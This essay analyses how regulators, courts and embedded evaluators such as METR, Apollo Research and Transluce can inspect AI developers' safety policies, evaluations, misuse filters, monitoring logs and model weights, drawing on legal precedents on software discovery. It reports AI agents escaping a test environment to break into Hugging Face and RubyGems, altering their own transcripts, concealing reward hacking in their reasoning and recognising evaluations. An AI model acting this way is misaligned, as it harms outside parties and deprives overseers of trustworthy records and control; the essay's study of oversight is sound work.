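Byrne's reply is persuasive, because Anthropic says it fears that rivals will read the evidence, and a parliamentary committee is not a rival. A committee could leak the evidence, but Anthropic has not explained why confidentiality terms would not prevent that. The European Commission is in a stronger position. If it needed the same information to assess Anthropic's compliance with the AI Act, it could demand it under Article 91 and fine the company for refusing.

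### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work with the company. Each has a defined task and gets only the access that OpenAI thinks the task requires.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to prioritise in that run, sample versions of the model saved during it, and read the monitoring records. In a second assessment, it plans to test whether OpenAI's monitors, which are safety mechanisms in the strict sense, catch misbehaviour.

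Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work.

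The published terms differ in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management generally | Attempts by models to undermine controls | OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, under the October terms | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
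| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Comment on redactions | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect the conclusions | May say if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's report on Anthropic came out a week after its staff finished their work there.

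The rule about employees could matter more than it seems, because the most revealing facts in the breath-test and Idaho benefits cases came from questioning the people who had built or run the software. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot report it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. It can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would at least alert readers.

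The ban on discussing internal models leaves a bigger gap. Developers use their newest models internally before release, and OpenAI's first assessments are supposed to focus partly on internal use. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will have access to at least one internal model. They will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will read only about released models.

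Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord under which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Altman's promise is therefore still unmet, although Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce's six weeks of access were not due to begin until early December, so its findings will come later.

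### Voluntary access and its limits

Speed is the clearest advantage of these agreements. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not use its powers over general-purpose models until August 2026. METR's team was inside Anthropic ten days after those powers began and published its results within three months.

Access under an agreement can also be deeper than a statute would provide. California receives a summary of the risks from a developer's internal models, whereas METR read the private risk report and questioned the people whose work the report described. Employees may speak more freely to an evaluator their employer has told them to trust than to an official gathering evidence for a fine. Because a company can redact the final report, it also has less reason to withhold secrets during the inspection.

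Evaluators can also pass on what they learn. METR gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Office will need people who know what to ask for under Article 92, and very few people have seen how a frontier developer operates internally without working for one.

The main objection is that the developer chooses the inspector and sets the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, none of whom are outsiders. Its best remedy is to publish a list of what it asked for and did not get.

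In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the October terms came out, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small for the job and Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

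METR has some financial independence. Anthropic does not pay it for the work, and it takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). But the companies supply free access and computing credits that METR needs for its research, so losing a developer's goodwill would still hurt it. Gyges's argument is strongest on authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic's commitment to METR rests on a promise by its chief executive. OpenAI's agreements are pilots that expire without any action by the company.

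In September 2026, the same month as Amodei's pledge, Anthropic used its freedom to decline and did not submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Anthropic may have had good reasons, and it says it continues to work with Britain's AI Security Institute. But it did not need a good reason to decline, whereas a developer that refused the European Commission access under Article 92 could be fined.

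Even an inspector nobody could dismiss would face a further problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but METR has to judge what the evidence means, and the redacted evidence about Anthropic's research often had several plausible readings. To develop better standards, researchers need to see that evidence and argue about it. On this view, Anthropic's redactions made one report harder to verify and also slowed the work that would make later inspections more reliable.

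METR has so far told Anthropic that its catastrophic risk was low, which is easy for a company to publish. A finding that a model is too dangerous to use would test the agreement more. Under the October terms, Anthropic could not veto that report, but METR could not make the company act on it.

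## Applying the precedents to AI safety mechanisms

METR and the other evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation. If a developer refuses access, anyone who wants to examine its safety mechanisms has to rely on the law, and most of the relevant law comes from disputes over much simpler software.

| Case | Who asked | Legal ground | What they sought | Form of access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
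| *State v. Chun*, 2007 | Drivers | Reliability of evidence | Breath-test source code | One software firm for each side | Granted |
| *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, 2015 | Criminal defendant | Criminal discovery | TrueAllele source code | None | Refused |
| *United States v. Johnson*, 2016 | Criminal defendant | Daubert hearing | FST source code | Defence expert under a protective order, then the public | Granted |
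| *State v. Pickett*, 2021 | Criminal defendant | Frye hearing | TrueAllele source code and development records | Defence expert under a protective order | Granted |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong*, from 2012 | Disabled adults | Due process | Idaho's budget formula | Inspection and copying by anyone | Granted, partly by agreement |
| *State v. Loomis*, 2016 | Convicted man | Due process | New sentencing without a secret score | None | Refused |
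| Houston teachers, 2017 | Teachers and their union | Due process | A way to check their ratings | Partial view for their expert | Settled without disclosure |
| BOSCO, 2025 | Civio | Freedom of information | Source code | A copy for Civio | Granted, but Civio had no code by the end of 2025 |
| Dun & Bradstreet, 2025 | Refused phone customer | EU data protection law | Logic of her credit score | Explanation, with private review of secrets | Granted in part |
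| California voting machines, 2007 | Secretary of State | Power to approve products | Source code and machines | State reviewers, with public findings | Obtained for three systems |
| Nevada slot machines | Gaming regulator | Power to approve products | Source code and machines | Laboratory and regulator, in confidence | Required before sale |
| Regulation AT, 2015–2020 | Market regulator | Proposed federal rule | Trading firms' source code | Inspection without a subpoena | Withdrawn |
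| *X Corp. v. Apple*, 2026 | Competitors | Civil discovery | OpenAI's source code | None | Refused |
| Amazon Just Walk Out, 2026 | Shoppers | Civil discovery | Source code | Limited code, without the development branch | Granted in part |
| ChatGPT logs, 2025–2026 | Publishers | Civil discovery | Users' conversations | Sample of 20 million under a protective order | Granted |

In most cases where individuals obtained access, the software had helped to decide something serious, such as a conviction or a disabled person's care. The individuals also asked for specific material and could say how they would use it. The court usually had a way to protect the software's owner, most often a protective order.

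Those conditions did not guarantee access. Loomis faced years of confinement, but the judges thought the score had made little difference to his sentence. Chubbs wanted the same program's code as Pickett, but a California court refused. Other requesters succeeded even though they were not challenging a decision about themselves. Civio acted for the public, the publishers were protecting their copyright, and regulators in California and Nevada could keep a product off the market until they had inspected it.

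In these precedents, access to the software depended heavily on who had to prove what. New Jersey prosecutors had to show that TrueAllele was reliable before a jury could hear its results, and a slot-machine maker has to show that its product meets Nevada's rules. Keeping the program secret would make either of these harder to prove. An AI developer in the United States does not usually have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, so it loses little by refusing an inspection. Someone who wants its safety records first needs a lawsuit or a statute that puts the safeguards at issue.

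The records someone should ask for depend on when they think something went wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that drew on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident.

### Safety policies

A developer's safety policy states which dangers it will test for and which results would lead it to add safeguards or delay a release. The policy resembles BOSCO's functional analysis, which described what the program should do and which Civio used to find apparent errors without seeing any code. California already requires large developers to publish their policies but allows redactions. The European Commission can demand the full text if needed to check compliance with the AI Act, and a plaintiff could ask for it in discovery.

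Outsiders can find gaps in a company's safety plans even from public documents. Cheng (2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic's public safety roadmap set no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Policies also change, so a court needs the version that applied when the harm occurred. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* makes this easier by listing the goals the company has completed or significantly altered and the date it set them.

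Publication suits these documents best, as long as a regulator can compare the public version with the original. But no one can tell from a policy whether the company followed it, just as no one could tell from New Jersey's calibration procedure whether a technician had used the thermometer.

### Evaluation results

Developers run evaluations to find out what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The closest precedents for these evaluations are the validation studies of DNA software. Prosecutors had thirty-six studies of TrueAllele, and the court still allowed Pickett's expert to examine the software further. In New York, researchers could measure the effect of FST's hidden function because the laboratory had handed over its raw validation data.

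AI companies already publish long summaries of their safety testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and testing by outsiders. A summary is less useful than the raw results for judging how hard the testers tried. A model may appear unable to do something dangerous because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. The raw results would show how many attempts they made, which ones they left out and whether the model came close.

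The European Commission could demand such results under the AI Act. A plaintiff could also demand them if their injury involved the danger being tested. Either could then check whether the public summary faithfully reflected the internal record, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports.

The detailed results should go to a regulator or to an expert under a protective order, because some test questions concern weapons and later models may learn the answers to any published questions in training, which would make their scores meaningless. The public can still see the scores, the number of attempts and a general account of the method.

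### Misuse filters

A misuse filter checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks material such as help with weapons. Some users try to defeat it, and disclosing how it works risks helping them, a risk that barely existed with DNA software. France's benefits fund cited a similar risk of evasion when it withheld its current scoring formula. The best precedent is California's voting-machine review, which published what an attacker could achieve but withheld sensitive details.

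Test records would usually reveal more than the filter's code. For example, a company might find that its filter misses 2 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. It relaxes the filter, which then misses 5 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.2 percent of harmless ones. If users send 100 million harmless requests a day, the filter now wrongly blocks 800,000 fewer of them, but it lets through two and a half times as many dangerous ones. This might appear in the code only as a changed number, but the test records and the messages about them would show what the company knew when it made the change.

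Companies keep records of this kind. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties on its biological-weapons filters, paying outsiders to find flaws. It compared these programmes with an automated system it built to find weaknesses in its filters. The goal was for the system to match or exceed what all the participants could find together, and the company announced in October that it had succeeded. A plaintiff or regulator could ask for the comparison without requiring Anthropic to run new tests.

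Testers can also publish useful results without helping attackers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, but that the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI uses its findings to work with developers on strengthening their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A court's expert could similarly test the filter on the developer's computers, report how often it failed and keep the successful attacks confidential.

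### Monitoring logs and written reasoning

Developers also monitor their models in use, especially agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that a second AI model now commonly reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The logs can show whether this monitor raised an alert and how staff responded. The orders to produce ChatGPT conversations are the nearest precedent, although they did not cover internal alerts.

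In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but was not running at the time. An inspector could confirm from the logs that the system was not running without understanding how the model worked.

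Logs also record how people respond to warnings. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on another incident, in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. If the agent had harmed someone in those hours, the delay could be central to a negligence claim.

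The agents themselves may have tampered with the evidence. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful alterations. It could not rule out that it had missed more skillful alterations.

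Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that record an agent's work as carefully as any other critical security system. Nevada's rules for slot machines suggest one way to do so. A developer could store a hash of each log entry where the agent could not reach it, and an inspector could use the hashes to detect later changes to the log. The hashes would not reveal an entry that was false when the agent wrote it.

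After an incident, a victim such as Hugging Face could seek all the relevant logs under a protective order. Routine checks need a broader view. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company test specific claims about its monitors. These include claims that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, would detect a model operating outside the company's control, and are themselves trustworthy. The first claim would have been false at OpenAI in July.

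### Model weights and training code

A model's weights are the nearest equivalent of the source code in *Chun* and *Pickett*. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors needed to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With access to the weights, they could search for failures more effectively, examine the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary tests had missed. The paper also recommended giving auditors documents, training details and the developer's own test results, which would help them decide where to look.

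In more recent proposals for embedded evaluation, such as monika_j and Hobbhahn's, evaluators start from a safety claim and look for evidence that could test it. This fits the precedents better, because courts have favoured specific requests over demands for everything. An auditor testing whether the monitors cover every internal use needs deployment records, and one testing whether a model hides an ability may well need the weights.

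The training code and its records would show what the developer rewarded the model for doing. For example, they might reveal that a chatbot earned higher scores for agreeing with users, which would matter to a family who blamed it for encouraging a delusion.

A leak of weights could do more damage than a leak of the Alcotest code, because the thief would have a working model and could run it without the developer's filters or monitors. The weights should therefore stay on the developer's computers while an expert runs agreed experiments there. The Commission could try to require this under the AI Act, while a private plaintiff would have to overcome the reasoning in *X Corp.*

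Access is also useless if nobody can run the model any more. According to Henry, METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. A court can reduce this risk if it orders the developer to preserve a working copy before the court decides who may test it.

### The difficulty of reading a learned system

Civio could compare BOSCO's code with a published regulation clause by clause, but a model's weights contain no line stating when it will refuse a dangerous request. Even developers struggle to work out why their models behave as they do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's specialists have moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change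 a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted by Henry).

This objection is strong against treating access to weights as the main goal but weaker against inspection in general, because several of the earlier discoveries, including those in *Chun* and in Idaho, did not come from reading code. Many AI safety mechanisms are also conventional software or human procedures, so an inspector can find out whether a monitor was running or who relaxed a filter without having to explain the model's weights.

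Inspectors may also need more access because the model is hard to interpret. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and outsiders cannot check the findings without some access to the model's internal activity.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a breath-test machine, which cannot distinguish a driver's breath from a laboratory sample, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an inspector could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

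The model may have considered that it was being tested without changing its behaviour. Inspectors could compare cases in which it voiced suspicion with similar cases in which it did not, but it voiced suspicion in 96 percent of cases, so there would be few to compare against. Logs from ordinary use are better evidence because the model was doing real work. However, they contain other people's information, so inspectors would have to accept smaller samples or stricter confidentiality terms. If a company shares only test results, inspectors may see only the model's best behaviour, so this objection strengthens the case for giving them access to monitoring logs.

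### Reasoning that leaves things out

A model's written reasoning can leave out part of how it reached its decision. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a small training run, separate from any model it released, in which the model's written reasoning influenced its training. According to the results Cheng quotes from the report, signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly, rose by 26 percent in the model's solutions, while words about such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

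An inspector who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the cheating had declined. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

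The problem may grow even if developers follow that advice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. AISI researchers, including Taylor and Goldowsky-Dill, say that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

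Inspectors can compare the reasoning with the actions, as Google did. They should also ask for training records that show whether the developer rewarded or penalised the reasoning, because that affects how far they can trust it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) accepts that monitors which read reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, but recommends using them alongside other methods. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) goes further and argues that developers should not make models more capable at the cost of making them harder to scrutinise. A court or regulator could support that aim by treating poor records as a reason to doubt a developer's account, as the special master in *Chun* was prepared to do when Draeger withheld its code.

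### Harm without a claimant

Pickett faced a murder charge and CK was denied a phone contract, but a model that slightly raises the risk of catastrophe gives no particular person a claim. US federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Someone who only fears what a future model might do would probably never reach discovery.

This limits courts, and regulators are better placed to act. California examined its voting machines without requiring any voter to prove that an attacker had altered a vote. Freedom-of-information law does not require an injury either, but California has exempted from it the reports that developers file under SB 53.

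Some recent AI incidents did have identifiable victims, including Hugging Face, but victims may not know what happened to them. O'Keefe and Winter report that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May 2026, and that independent researchers discovered this only much later. A company cannot ask for the logs of an attack it does not know about, so a right to inspect depends on rules that make developers notify those affected.

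### Frequent updates

By the time an expert finishes examining a model, the company may have replaced it or changed its filters several times. The same problem arose with TrueAllele and BOSCO, though they presumably changed much more slowly.

Developers could label each log entry with the exact version of the model, filter and settings that produced it, and keep the versions involved in a serious incident. Inspectors would then know what to ask for. A regulator that had already approved one version could concentrate on significant changes, much as Nevada lets some minor updates go ahead before the paperwork is complete. The developer should not decide alone which changes are significant. For example, New York's DNA laboratory considered its hidden function too minor to need approval.

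### The danger of disclosure

Outsiders who receive details of a filter's weaknesses or a model's weights might leak them or have them stolen. Spain's Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in the BOSCO case because the government had not identified a specific risk. An AI company could often be more specific. AISI found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and a developer may be unable to fix a weakness quickly. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but not to withhold how often attacks succeed or when the company learned of them.

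Inspection can also cause harm directly. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its work. A government body with specialist staff needed those changes, so a court should be cautious about letting a litigant's expert run a powerful model on an ordinary office network.

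The best reply is to match the conditions of inspection to the danger. An expert can inspect the model on isolated computers at the developer's premises and leave with the results but not the model. This would resemble the order Pickett's lawyers proposed, without the harsher conditions that Cybergenetics wanted.

### A family's three requests

Suppose a chatbot encourages a man's delusion over several weeks and he is seriously injured. His family sues the developer for negligence, alleging that a filter should have detected the crisis and that the developer knew the filter was unreliable. They ask for the filter's test records, then its code, and finally the chatbot's weights.

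Neither test from the earlier cases would bind the judge. The New Jersey Appellate Division wrote its four factors in *Pickett* for DNA software in criminal trials, and a magistrate judge in Texas issued the order in *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026). The judge could still use *Pickett* to decide whether the family needs the material and *X Corp.* to decide whether it is relevant and proportionate. Under the Texas order, the party resisting disclosure must also show why a request is improper, and a document can be relevant without proving anything by itself.

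The family asks for records of tests of the crisis filter in the versions that ran during those weeks, and of any decisions to change its settings. Under *Pickett*, they have a rational basis for the request if their expert can point to messages in the transcript that should have triggered the filter and explain what the tests would reveal. The request is specific, and a protective order can cover the results. The fourth factor is any circumstances unique to the case, and here the family can argue that only the developer has these records. The court in *Pickett* allowed access to records of testing, bugs and changes.

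The request also passes the *X Corp.* test. The claim is about whether the filter worked and what the company knew, so the records are relevant. The family already has the conversation and the company's public reports but can't answer either question from them. Collecting existing test files should not be a heavy burden. The judge should grant the request, with other users' names removed from the records.

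The request for the code should depend on what the test records show. If they suggest that the filter detected the crisis but no warning reached the staff, the code that handles alerts could explain why. The family's expert could then identify the relevant part, which would satisfy the first two *Pickett* factors. If the filter failed to detect anything, its code might reveal little, because the filter may be a learned model. The expert would learn more by running the man's messages through a working copy of the filter.

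Under *X Corp.*, the developer could offer to stipulate that the filter did not respond. That would remove much of the need to see the code, but it would not settle whether the company could easily have prevented the failure. The judge could follow the Amazon case and order disclosure of the part of the code that was running at the time, without the unfinished versions. The expert could inspect and run that code on a secure computer.

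The family would probably fail to get the weights. Their expert would have to explain what they could learn from a copy of the weights that they couldn't learn by testing the same model on the developer's computers. A demand for the whole model is also hard to call specific, and a protective order offers less protection when a single leak could release a complete working system. *X Corp.* requires the family to try less sensitive sources first, and testing on the developer's computers is an obvious one.

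Chatbots can give different answers to the same messages, so the expert could replay the conversation 1,000 times up to the point where the man first described his delusion. If the chatbot encouraged the delusion in 30 replays, the estimated rate would be 3 percent, give or take about one percentage point. If it did so in 900, the developer would struggle to argue that the man's conversation was unusual. The expert would also need the chatbot's original instructions and settings, because changing them could change the rate.

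The judge should therefore order hosted testing and require the developer to preserve the weights, but should not let the family have a copy. That decision could change if the developer defended itself by describing the model's internal workings. The family's expert would then need to examine the same internal activity, still on the developer's computers, because the court would otherwise have only the company's interpretation of it.
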